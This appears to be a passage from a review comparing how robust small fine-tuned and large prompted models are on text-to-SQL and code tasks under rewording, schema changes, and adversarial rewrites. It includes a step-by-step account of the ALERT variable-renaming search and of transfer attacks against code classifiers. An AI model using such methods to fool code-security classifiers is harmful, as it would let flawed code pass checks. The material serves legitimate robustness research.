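| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.9% | 74.2% | 70.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 83.8% | 77.5% | 71.8% | 7.5% |
| OmniSQL-7B, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 77.3% | 76.1% | 10.3% |
| VCoT-SQL, 7B, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% | 8.6% |

VCoT-SQL has the highest accuracy on both perturbed sets. But its relative drop under synonyms is between those of the two GPT-4 models, so its advantage there comes from solving more of the unperturbed questions.

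A fine-tuned model seems to need a minimum size to outperform a large prompted one. *SQL-R1* (2025) trained models of 3B, 7B and 14B parameters with the same recipe, based on reinforcement learning. On Spider-Syn they scored 66.4%, 76.7% and 78.5%, compared with 74.0% for PURPLE, a GPT-4-based system. The 3B model also trailed PURPLE on Spider-DK and on Spider-Realistic, which removes explicit mentions of column names, while the 7B and 14B models beat PURPLE on both.

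Small score differences between papers deserve little weight, though. OmniSQL-7B scores 77.3% on Spider-Syn in *VCoT-SQL* and 69.6% in *SQL-R1*, a gap about as large as the effect of the synonyms.

The most extreme result is in *SQLoom* (2026), where a fine-tuned model of 1.7 billion parameters lost at most 0.6 points on the three Spider variants. Agent systems, most of them built on GPT-4, lost 8.8 to 12.1 points on Spider-DK. The small model was trained to prefer correct queries over nearly correct ones, and its input included the three most similar solved questions about the same database. The result is good for a complete system, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning does to a small model.

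Background knowledge may be a weak spot for fine-tuned models. *OmniSQL* (2025) reports that the 14B and 32B versions of its model did worse on Spider-DK than their base models, even though fine-tuning mostly helped with synonyms. The paper suggests that broad pre-training had given the base models more of the common knowledge these questions require. However, the 7B version did better than its base model on Spider-DK, scoring 76.1% compared with 70.9%.

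### When the tables change

Renaming a column is a mild change. Real databases also gain tables, and their owners split or merge existing ones. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSchema*, made such changes to BIRD and kept the questions fixed. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, once on BIRD's ordinary training data and once with perturbed schemas added, and compared them with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The execution accuracies for Code Llama, a typical case, were:

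| Schema | Code Llama 7B, ordinary training data | Code Llama 7B, perturbed schemas added | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Irrelevant tables added | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| Tables split | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 43% | 45% | 45% |

Adding irrelevant tables lowered the score of each of the four fine-tuned models by about a third. GPT-4's execution accuracy held steady, though its F1 score for choosing the right tables fell from 89 to 86.

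The fine-tuned models made these errors because they had learned to join every table they saw. This worked on BIRD's ordinary training data, as used in this study, because each question came with only the tables its answer needed. To test this explanation, Zhang, Qian and colleagues retrained Code Llama with irrelevant tables in its input. When the test included extra tables, the model's F1 score for choosing the right ones rose from 58 to 88. The model was the same size as before, so a lack of parameters can't have been the main obstacle.

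However, the same retraining lowered the score on split tables from 72 to 67, and only training on all the types of change together improved both scores. Adding three solved examples to GPT-4's prompt helped when columns had been split but made no difference on average. In *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on unperturbed data helped a lot when the training queries resembled the target queries in structure and hardly at all when they didn't.

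### Knowing the benchmark's habits

Some of the advantage of fine-tuned models comes from the scoring. A question such as "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33?" doesn't say whether to return names, identification numbers or both. Fine-tuning on Spider trains a model to return the columns Spider's annotators usually chose. A prompted model lacks that training, and execution accuracy marks a reasonable choice wrong if it returns a different column. Codex's large drop on such questions may partly reflect unfamiliarity with Spider's conventions, as well as with conversational language.

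On 200 unperturbed BIRD questions, human judges accepted 62% of GPT-4's queries and 65% of those from the ordinary fine-tuned Code Llama. That gap is three points, compared with 11 in the table above. Code Llama was still more fragile. When irrelevant tables were added, the judges accepted 46% of its queries and 56% of GPT-4's.

Execution accuracy can also underrate fine-tuned models on databases outside their training data. On 91 questions about a bank's database, *CodeS* reports an execution accuracy of 11.0% for its 7B model fine-tuned on Spider, while human judges accepted 73.6% of its queries. For a GPT-4-based system, the figures were 26.4% and 79.1%. If a robustness test relies on execution accuracy alone, a difference in annotation habits can look like a failure to understand the question.

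### What is known about newer prompted models

The prompted models in these direct comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the small models' lead may not hold against the best models of late 2026. Studies of prompted models alone provide some further evidence.

Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, generated ten new questions for each of 1,000 Spider queries. Accuracy fell from 62.9% to 42.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 77.4% to 65.2% for GPT-4o-mini. These results may overstate the benefit of size, because each model wrote its own paraphrases and a weak model may write worse ones. Some paraphrases were also doubtful. For example, one original question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries, but its replacement, "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?", doesn't indicate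 that the answer should include an ID.

Memorisation also complicates the comparison, because Spider has been public for years. *SPENCE* (2026) uses paraphrases to look for signs that models have already seen text-to-SQL benchmarks. If a prompted model remembers some of the original questions, part of its drop under rewording occurs because that memory helps less with the new wording.

Newer models are still sensitive to how a question is worded and how the tables are organized, some much more than others. *SQLStructEval* (2026) had models answer each question repeatedly and recorded the most common structure of their queries. For GPT-5-mini, at least one paraphrase changed that structure in 180 of 200 questions. It wrote an average of 13.2 different structures across the paraphrases of a question, while Gemini-3-Pro wrote 1.5. Two differently built queries can both be right, so these counts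 don't measure accuracy. More worryingly, *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) found that models often gave very different answers to the same question when the same data was stored in a different but equivalent set of tables.

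## Which is more robust at finding flaws in code and translating it?

In the most direct comparison, the answer depended on the task. One small fine-tuned model kept more of its accuracy than five of six large prompted models when finding security flaws in perturbed code. Large models mostly lost less performance than small ones when translating programs from one language to another. Neither result is firm, and the first is unexpected because researchers have repeatedly fooled small fine-tuned models by renaming variables.

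### How a renaming search works

Much of that reputation comes from ALERT, the renaming search that Yang and colleagues published in 2022. It needs the model's confidence in each answer but not the model's weights.

ALERT aims to replace variable names only with ones that a programmer might choose. It hides a variable name and has a pre-trained model fill the gap, which gives up to 60 suggestions for each place the variable appears. It keeps the 30 whose numerical representations are closest to that of the original name. Four programmers rated a sample of the results close to 4 out of 5 for naturalness.

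Next, ALERT works out which variables matter most to the classifier. At each place where a variable appears, it swaps the name for a marker meaning "unknown word" and records how far the confidence in the right answer falls:

importance of a variable = sum over its appearances of (confidence with the name shown − confidence with the name hidden)

ALERT first runs a greedy search, which starts with the most important variable and tries each candidate name in turn. If a name changes the classifier's answer, the search stops. Otherwise, ALERT keeps the name that lowered the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next variable. This search can get stuck because the best new name for one variable may depend on the names of the others. If it does, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of different renamings, combines pairs of them or changes single names at random,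 and retains the versions that lower the confidence most.

Yang and colleagues ran ALERT against fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The two models share an architecture, but GraphCodeBERT's pre-training also covered how values pass between variables.

| Task | CodeBERT, clean accuracy | CodeBERT, greedy search only | CodeBERT, full ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
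| Vulnerability prediction | 63.76% | 49.42% | 53.62% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | 96.97% | 23.20% | 27.79% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | 90.35% | 30.28% | 35.78% | 61.47% |

(The last three columns are attack success rates.)

The greedy search accounts for most of the successful attacks on CodeBERT, so even a fairly simple search is enough to cause errors. But attack success rates vary so much by task that it is hard to call either model fragile overall. Attacks succeeded more often against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, but less often in clone detection.

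Low accuracy may explain part of the vulnerability result. A classifier that is right 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question probably has low confidence in many of its correct answers, so a small change to the code can flip them.

The authorship result has a different problem. Variable names are part of a programmer's style, so renaming them removes evidence of who wrote a program, even though the program still does the same thing. A model that changes its answer after the renaming isn't clearly making a mistake. The test also had only 132 files.

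### A reassessment in 2025

*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven search methods on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. It used the same three tasks and a fourth, in which a model must identify which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves.

Against newly fine-tuned CodeBERT models, greedy search succeeded on 54.58% of vulnerability predictions, 23.67% of clone judgments and 33.94% of authorship judgments, all within about five percentage points of the 2022 figures. If anything, ALERT understates how fragile these models are. It succeeded 47.8% of the time on average across the three models and four tasks, but the rate rose to 61.4% when Wen and colleagues paired the genetic algorithm with a different greedy search and chose names by how little they changed the representation of the whole program.

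They also measured how much the search method affects the damage, using random strings such as `IXSfZ` as the new names. Trying strings at random changed 26% of correct answers on average. A greedy search changed 46%, using about seven times as many queries, and a genetic algorithm changed 53%, using more than 150 times as many. The models were the same throughout, so the choice of search alone could double their measured fragility.

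The choice of new names also matters. In clone detection, random strings changed fewer than 6% of answers on average under every search method, while plausible names changed between 14% and 18%. Testing with only random strings would therefore have understated the effect of renaming.

### Finding flaws: the same rewrites for every model

ALERT and its successors don't show how robust large prompted models are, because these studies searched only against small fine-tuned ones. *SoK* tests both kinds of model on vulnerability detection by giving them all the same rewritten functions, with no search. The small model, UniXcoder fine-tuned on BigVul, had been well ahead of the six large models on unperturbed functions.

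The test used 100 vulnerable and 100 sound functions in each of C and C++. The six rewrites were designed to mislead a reader who goes by appearances:

| Rewrite | What it tries to do |
|---|---|
| Rename variables to words associated with vulnerabilities | Make code look dangerous |
| Put "vulnerable" in the name of a safe function | Make safe code look dangerous |
| Put "non-vulnerable" in the name of an unsafe function | Make dangerous code look safe |
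| Add risky library calls such as `strcpy`, used safely | Make code look dangerous |
| Add a sanitising call that doesn't fix the flaw | Make dangerous code look safe |
| Define a macro that has a safe function's name but calls an unsafe one | Make dangerous code look safe |

Averaged over the rewrites, accuracy changed as follows, relative to its original value:

| Model | Relative change in accuracy |
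|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

UniXcoder was therefore the most accurate model and one of the two most robust. Among the large models, Gemini was the most accurate on clean code but also lost the most accuracy when the code was altered. All six large models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

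GPT-4o's first place is weak evidence of robustness because gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Under the first four rewrites, GPT-4o lost 6.3% of its accuracy on C and gained 6.7% on C++. *SoK* attributes the gain largely to low accuracy before the perturbation in one of the tests.

The samples are also small, so the 1.7-point gap between GPT-4o and UniXcoder doesn't show which is more robust. For a model with about 60% accuracy on 100 functions, the 95% margin of error is roughly ten points either way, and the test with the useless sanitising call had only 22 functions in C and 6 in C++. UniXcoder's lead over Gemini is more believable because it is large in both languages. Under the first four rewrites, UniXcoder lost 2.5% on C and 6.9% on C++, while Gemini lost 29.1% and 31.5%.

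A bigger worry is that UniXcoder's familiarity with BigVul may have made it look more robust as well as more accurate. The rewritten functions still come from BigVul's projects. If UniXcoder had learned to recognise those projects by their macros or coding style, and which of them tend to have flaws, renaming a function or adding a library call would leave most of those clues in place. Its answers would stay the same because it recognised the projects, which would not help with another organisation's code. *SoK* itself lists leakage between training and test data as a recurring problem in this field.

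The large models' performance depended on the prompt. Llama 4's F1 score was 0.51 with a lightly edited prompt from an earlier study and 0.62 with the one that *SoK* adopted. A better prompt might also reduce the losses under perturbation, since a user can tell a model to ignore names and check what the code does.

Misleading function names and useless sanitising calls lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model, which suggests that both rely partly on shortcuts. Renamed variables and deceptive macros mostly had little effect. Adding safe uses of `strcpy` and `strcat` made Qwen3, Claude and Gemini more likely to answer "vulnerable" and the other models, including UniXcoder, more likely to answer "not vulnerable". UniXcoder was trained only on ordinary data, so adding rewritten functions to that data might reduce its remaining losses in accuracy.

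### Translating programs

For translation, *SoK* compares the same six large models with small fine-tuned ones, including CodeT5, PLBART, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. It uses two benchmarks of very different quality.

The better one is CoTR, which covers translation between Java and Python. Its perturbations exchange one form of loop for another, rewrite expressions and conditions, and reorder code, all without changing what the program does. Tests then check whether the translated program works. The large models had these scores, averaged over five ways of prompting:

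| Model | Java to Python, clean accuracy | Relative drop | Python to Java, clean accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2% | 7.8% | 80.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.4% | 7.8% | 74.6% | 6.6% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 82.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2% | 13.3% | 79.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 13.1% | 55.8% | 38.3% |

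*SoK* reports that the small models lost more performance than the large ones under every type of rewrite. The one bad result for a large model, Qwen3's 38.3%, occurred because the benchmark needs a bare Java method and Qwen3 often returned something else that the tests couldn't run. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

The three models that reason at length before they answer, o3, Gemini and Qwen3, lost more performance than the other three. This is surprising, because extra reasoning might be expected to help a model handle a rewritten loop, and step-by-step reasoning usually did reduce the losses in Lam and colleagues' tests of reading code.

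The second benchmark, CodeRobustness, covers translation between Java and C#. It scores translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of words the output shares with a reference translation, and doesn't run the translated code. Before perturbation, the small models averaged 79.0 and the large ones between 16.8 and 28.9.

| Perturbation | Small models, score after | Small models, relative drop | Large models, score after | Large models, relative drop |
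|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code rebuilt from its syntax tree, breadth first | 13.3 | 83% | 7.7 to 13.3 | 46% to 69% |
| Code rebuilt from its syntax tree, depth first | 11.7 | 85% | 7.1 to 13.0 | 35% to 72% |
| Part of the syntax tree deleted | 34.6 | 56% | 9.5 to 17.3 | 26% to 47% |
| Signature changed | 71.0 | 10% | 11.9 to 25.9 | 10% to 29% |

(The relative drops are calculated from the average scores. A syntax tree is a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together, and a signature is the line that gives a function's name and inputs.)

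The large models had smaller relative drops than the small models under every perturbation except the signature change, that is, under three of the four. *SoK* draws this conclusion, but the numbers support it only weakly.

Deleting part of the syntax tree removes part of the program. A model that faithfully translated what remained would lose points because the reference still includes the deleted part, while a model that filled the gap from memory of similar training examples would score higher. Rebuilding code level by level from its syntax tree is also likely to scramble the word order, and it isn't clear what a correct translation of scrambled code would be. These three perturbations are therefore weak tests of whether a model is robust to harmless changes.

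The large models' low clean scores also distort the comparison. The small models had trained on 10,300 examples from the same collection and had learned its style, so their wording matched the references closely. A large model can translate a program correctly in different words and still get a poor BLEU score. After the tree-based rebuilding, nearly all the models scored between 7 and 14. A fall from 79 to about 12 is a much larger relative drop than a fall from 29 to about 12, even if the resulting translations are equally poor.

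The small models' advantage on signatures may come from the same arithmetic. They lost 8.0 points on average, while the large models lost only 3.0 to 5.1. The small models come out ahead only when the losses are divided by the clean scores, and even then Claude is about level with them, with a drop of 10.5% against their 10.1%. *SoK* found that the large models looked more robust under two other similarity measures than under BLEU, especially on signatures.

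Finally, *SoK* took the small models' results on both translation benchmarks from the papers that introduced those benchmarks, but tested the large models on a sample of 200 examples from each, so some of the difference could come from the choice of examples. This matters less for CoTR, where the perturbations are sound and the large models' advantage held across all types of rewrite. The CoTR results are the main evidence that large models are more robust at translation.

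### Do inputs that fool small models also fool large ones?

If a small model and a large one shared weaknesses, a tester could search for them on the small one, which takes less compute, and use the results to attack the large one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The overlap would also suggest that size and broad pre-training don't remove the weaknesses that a search finds.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, tried this with a model of only 48 million parameters, trained to name Python functions from their code. They had full access to its weights, so they could calculate which edits would increase its error most. The edits could change up to five places in a function, for example by renaming a variable, adding a print statement or adding dead code. They then gave 1,000 of these functions to large models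 of the time, with a list of 500 possible names to choose from.

| Model | Named correctly before the edits | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, attacked directly | 100% (by selection) | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.0% |

They also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, but it named only 9% of the original functions correctly, so its 53% success rate means little.

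Edits designed to fool the small model thus changed between a fifth and a third of the large models' correct answers. The experiment didn't test five random edits of the same kind, which might have had a similar effect, so it doesn't prove that the models share particular weaknesses. The functions also had no line breaks or indentation, because the small model took them in that form, so even the unedited versions would have been unusual input for a model trained on normal Python.

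The large models' answers were also unstable on unedited code. When Zhang and colleagues added examples of edited code to GPT-4's prompt, the model misnamed 8% of the unedited functions it had previously named correctly. This instability may account for some of the 21%.

The same prompts also worked as a defence. The added examples cut the attack success rate from 21.0% to 14.6% for GPT-4 and from 23.0% to 10.9% for Claude 2, but they did not help GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote a more effective instruction after seeing which kinds of edit to expect. This instruction, to restore the original code before naming the function, lowered the rate to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 6.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got about 5% of the unedited functions wrong with the same instruction, so the edits were no longer doing visible harm. The defence relies on knowing roughly what the attacker will do. A small classifier can't follow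 such an instruction, but a user could clean up the code before passing it to the classifier.

Newer transfer studies are harder to interpret, mostly because they test the large models on a different task. Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, used CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder to choose where to insert harmless material, such as unused variables, comments and loops that never run. The small models had to identify a program's author or classify a function as defective or not, whereas the large models received the original and edited code together and had to determine whether the two were equivalent.

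By this measure the attack succeeded on 17% to 65% of examples for Code Llama 7B, 7% to 26% for StarCoder2-3B and 3% to 10% for StarCoder. Code Llama therefore often fails to recognise a harmless edit, even when told to ignore code that never runs, but these figures don't show that such an edit would change its prediction of whether a function is defective. Li and Tang suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable, but three models with such different results can't support that.

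Wen and colleagues similarly changed the task when they tested GPT-3.5 on authorship. The small models had to pick an author from 66 candidates, while GPT-3.5 had to say whether the same person wrote two pieces of code. The renamings' average success rate against GPT-3.5 ranged from 7% to 42%, depending on the search method that produced them. Each combination of search method and small model had only ten examples. When renamings that fooled one small model were tried on another, with the task unchanged, 24% to 33% succeeded on average.

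Renaming attacks seem to transfer between models in code search as well. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) reports that changing identifiers misled a range of code search models and systems that use a large language model to find relevant files in a repository. The paper leaves open why the attacks transfer.

*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) points in the opposite direction from Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4 rewrote programs according to set instructions, such as removing the comments. The rewrites fooled Code Llama 56.57% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, 28.74% of the time. For CodeBERT and three other models with 125 million parameters, the rates were between 15.72% and 17.92%. The smaller models were more robust here, and no search had put them at a disadvantage. But comments, like variable names, are evidence of authorship.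 A larger model may have learned to use more of that evidence, and would then lose more when GPT-4 removed it.

### Searches for small models, fixed rewrites for large ones

Small models would have a better reputation for robustness if testers had treated both kinds of model alike. ALERT, which searches for rewrites that fool the model, changed 54% of CodeBERT's correct answers about vulnerabilities. In *SoK*, which used fixed rewrites, UniXcoder lost 6% of its accuracy and Gemini lost 19%. *SoK* applied the same rewrites to both kinds of model and found small models more robust at this task, but comparing the ALERT figure with Gemini's would suggest that large models are far more robust. The two studies used different small models and different data, but ALERT's search probably accounts for much of the gap between 54% and 6%.

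Two of the studies suggest that searching roughly doubles an attack's success rate. In Wen and colleagues' tests with random strings, searching raised the average success rate from 26% to as much as 53%. In Li and Tang's tests on defect detection, the average for the three small models rose from 11.5% with random insertions to 23.6% with guided ones.

Transfer attacks have the same bias. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the edits were optimised against the small model, so its 44.8% and GPT-4's 21.0% can't be compared directly. A search aimed at GPT-4 would presumably have found edits that worked better on it.

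Few researchers run such searches, for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues considered attacks optimised directly on large models too expensive. ALERT also needs a confidence score for every answer, which a commercial service may not provide. Howe and colleagues ran the same attacks on models of very different sizes, but those were fine-tuned text classifiers whose weights they could inspect. A fair test for code could allow both kinds of model the same number of queries and use a search that needs only their final answers.

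## Does fine-tuning leave a model less robust than it was before?

Fine-tuning does not generally make a model less robust. In the most direct before-and-after comparison, fine-tuning on a large and varied set of programming instructions made code models much better at handling reworded requests, although part of that gain probably has little to do with wording. Fine-tuning on one narrow task is riskier. It often makes a model worse at other tasks, and models tuned on narrow data can be very sensitive to rewording, but the evidence on rewording doesn't include measurements from before fine-tuning.

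### The same models before and after

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning removes the differences in size and pre-training that confound most comparisons of small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones. Liu and colleagues did this with five code models: StarCoderBase at 1 and 3 billion parameters, CodeGen-2B-multi, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Code Llama 7B. They loaded Code Llama at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision, giving six configurations.

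Their training set, Evo, contains 30,087 programming instructions with answers. They made 32 perturbed versions of it and fine-tuned each configuration on the original and on every perturbed version, producing 198 fine-tuned models.

The nine perturbations change only the wording of the request. Three change characters (random typos, swapped letters, changes of case), three change words (added synonyms, substituted synonyms, different word endings) and three change whole sentences (translation to another language and back, a shift to the past tense, a shift to the future tense). The main test used 161 HumanEval problems, first as written ("clean") and then with a mixture of all nine changes ("perturbed"). The table gives accuracy before and after rewording, with the relative drop in brackets.

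| Model | Base model | Tuned on clean data | Tuned on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 15.3% → 3.0% (80%) | 21.3% → 17.9% (16%) | 20.2% → 17.7% (12%) |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 20.2% → 3.1% (85%) | 25.3% → 23.6% (7%) | 24.3% → 23.8% (2%) |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 14.3% → 4.7% (67%) | 13.8% → 14.3% (−4%) | 14.2% → 14.7% (−4%) |
| Code Llama 7B, 32-bit | 28.7% → 3.2% (89%) | 35.4% → 25.4% (28%) | 33.0% → 29.3% (11%) |
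| Code Llama 7B, 16-bit | 28.6% → 3.1% (89%) | 37.9% → 31.3% (17%) | 37.5% → 33.0% (12%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4% → 20.2% (59%) | 51.5% → 45.2% (12%) | 50.0% → 42.4% (15%) |
| Mean | 26.1% → 6.2% (78.2%) | 30.9% → 26.3% (12.8%) | 29.9% → 26.8% (8.2%) |

After fine-tuning, every configuration lost a much smaller share of its correct answers when problems were reworded, and nearly all of the improvement came from training on clean examples. Fine-tuning on clean data raised mean accuracy on reworded problems by 20 points. Using perturbed examples instead raised it by another half a point, less than one problem in 161.

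### Why did the base models do so badly?

The base models' results are suspicious. Five of the six configurations solved only 3% to 5% of the reworded problems. Code Llama solved about as many of these as StarCoderBase-1B, although it had solved nearly twice as many of the original problems. If rewording had simply made the problems harder, Code Llama should have kept some of its lead, as DeepSeek-Coder did.

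The kind of change also made little difference to the base model. StarCoderBase-1B lost 85% of its score under character changes such as typos, 81% under word changes, and 78% under sentence changes such as a shift to the past tense. After fine-tuning on clean data, the drops were 33%, 14% and 11%. This is closer to what one would expect if the altered wording itself caused the drops, since typos garble a request more than a change of tense does.

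Other tests of base models found milder effects. In ReCode, Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen-2B-multi, which had almost the same clean accuracy (14.0%) and lost 65% of its score under worst-case scoring. Liu and colleagues report a 67% drop for this model under ordinary scoring, which should be much more lenient. Their mean drop for base models, 78.2%, is larger than the worst-case drop of any of the nine models ReCode tested on reworded HumanEval docstrings. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, the closely related CodeGen-2B-mono never lost more than about 24% under similar changes.

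The rewording can't have removed the information that the models needed, because the models tuned on clean data still solved 85% as many reworded problems as original ones. (Some rewordings are doubtful, though. One original problem asks whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold, and its replacement could mean that every pair has to be that close.)

A likelier explanation is that the base models had not learned to follow instructions. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, so a base model given a slightly odd description may continue with more description or some other function instead of the code the user wanted. The model learns from Evo's examples to follow a request with a complete solution.

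CodeGen-2B-multi fits this explanation well. Fine-tuning on clean data didn't help it solve more of the original problems, but its accuracy on the reworded ones rose from 4.7% to 14.3%. It seems to have already had the necessary programming ability. Liu and colleagues also ran a style checker on samples of the models' output, which found eight syntax errors for CodeGen before fine-tuning and none after, whether the training data was clean or perturbed. These results don't prove the explanation. Someone would have to read the base models' wrong answers to see whether they misunderstood the requests or never attempted them. Another check would be to add a few solved problems to the base models' prompts, which would show them the expected form of an answer without changing their weights.

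If this explanation is right, the fall from 78.2% to 12.8% overstates how much fine-tuning improved the models' ability to handle varied wording. A user would still prefer the fine-tuned model.

Instruction training helped in ordinary language tasks too. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions. The chat version was more robust to changes in the instructions for judging sentiment and grammar. But instruction training does not guarantee robustness. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations shared by users, lost an average of 69% of its score in the same benchmark, more than any of the other five models in the main comparison. Vicuna was also weak on several tasks even with unaltered instructions, so its training may simply have been poor.

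### What did the perturbed examples add?

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on perturbed data makes models more robust than fine-tuning on clean data, but slightly reduces ordinary accuracy. The relative drop in accuracy on reworded problems supports this on average, with a mean of 8.2% after fine-tuning on perturbed data and 12.8% after fine-tuning on clean data. However, the models fine-tuned on perturbed data scored 1.0 point lower on the original problems and only 0.5 points higher on the reworded ones, so about two-thirds of the narrowing of the gap came from doing worse on the originals.

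The detailed results for StarCoderBase-1B show how far the relative drop can mislead. Each column of this table is a version of the model, and each row is a set of test problems:

| Test problems | Base | Tuned on clean data | Tuned on character changes | Tuned on word changes | Tuned on sentence changes | Tuned on all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.3% | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
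| Character changes | 2.3% | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 2.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Sentence changes | 3.4% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

The model trained on word changes solved 16.5% of the problems with word changes, fewer than the 18.4% solved by the model tuned on clean data. Its relative drop under word changes was smaller, 3.5% against 13.6%, only because it had become so much worse at the original problems.

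The mixture of all nine changes worked better. It lowered the score on the original problems by 1.1 points and raised the score under character changes by 2.3 points. Scores under word and sentence changes stayed almost the same.

DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model in the study, is the clearest exception to the general conclusion. Its relative drop was 12.23% after fine-tuning on clean data and 15.20% after fine-tuning on perturbed data, and the perturbed data lowered its accuracy on both the original and the reworded problems. The 2.8-point loss on the reworded problems amounts to only four or five problems, so it may be noise. Alternatively, a model that already handles rewording fairly well may have little to learn from perturbed examples.

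Code Llama gained the most from perturbed examples. Without its two configurations, the mean relative drop would be 7.8% with clean data and 6.5% with perturbed data. These figures may be noisy, because after fine-tuning on the same clean data, Code Llama's relative drop was 28% at 32-bit precision and 17% at 16-bit precision. Liu and colleagues report only minor variation across five random seeds, but this 11-point gap is more than twice the average benefit they attribute to perturbed data. In their significance test for models trained and tested on the mixture, the improvement over clean data had a p-value of 0.16, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

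These results are all for Python. In preliminary tests on Java and C++, performance was notably worse, and Liu and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over.

Evo also differs from the data people usually have in mind when they worry about fine-tuning. It covers many kinds of programming request, with 56% of its examples in Python, 15% in Java and 2% in C++. This variety may be why clean data worked nearly as well as perturbed data. A company that tunes a model on one task, with every request in the same form, may not get the same result.

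### Training on one task and testing on another

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examines what a narrow training set does to a model's other skills. The study used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, so improvement in basic instruction-following can't hide a loss as easily as it could in the experiment with Evo.

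Shibaev and colleagues took all their training data from Django, a Python web framework, and turned its code into three tasks. In generation, the model receives a file with one method (a function that belongs to a class) missing and writes that method from a description. In completion, it receives the first half of a method and writes the rest. In repair, it receives a file with one broken method and an error report, and returns a corrected version. They fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, using 3,180 methods, and tested it on all three tasks using 359 others. They kept related classes together in either the training or the test set, so that training on code closely related to the test code couldn't raise a model's score. To test the models on code less like the training data, they also used 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

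| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 52.9% | 51.0% | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| 7B, generation | 58.2% | 50.1% | 15.9% | 16.4% |
| 7B, completion | 19.8% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 15.0% |
| 7B, repair | 55.7% | 51.3% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| 32B, before fine-tuning | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| 32B, generation | 71.0% | 54.6% | 42.9% | 22.9% |
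| 32B, completion | 66.0% | 74.7% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| 32B, repair | 69.1% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 25.5% |

Every model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on. Of the 18 scores on other tasks, 13 fell and five rose. Several of these changes are tiny (the 0.3-point falls on LiveCodeBench amount to one problem each), and the study ran each test only once. Among changes of more than four points, six were falls and one was a rise, which still suggests that narrow tuning does some harm on other tasks.

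Training on completion did the most damage. The 7B model's score on generation fell from 52.9% to 19.8%, and its score on repair fell almost to zero. Shibaev and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the output format. Training on completion teaches a model to return only the second half of a method, but the other two tasks need a whole one, so the model will fail them even if it still understands the code.

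The 32B model mixed up the formats less than the 7B model did. After the same training on completion, its generation score rose slightly, although its repair score fell by about half. But training on generation or repair lowered the 32B model's other scores by up to 5.6 points, compared with at most 2.0 for the 7B model.

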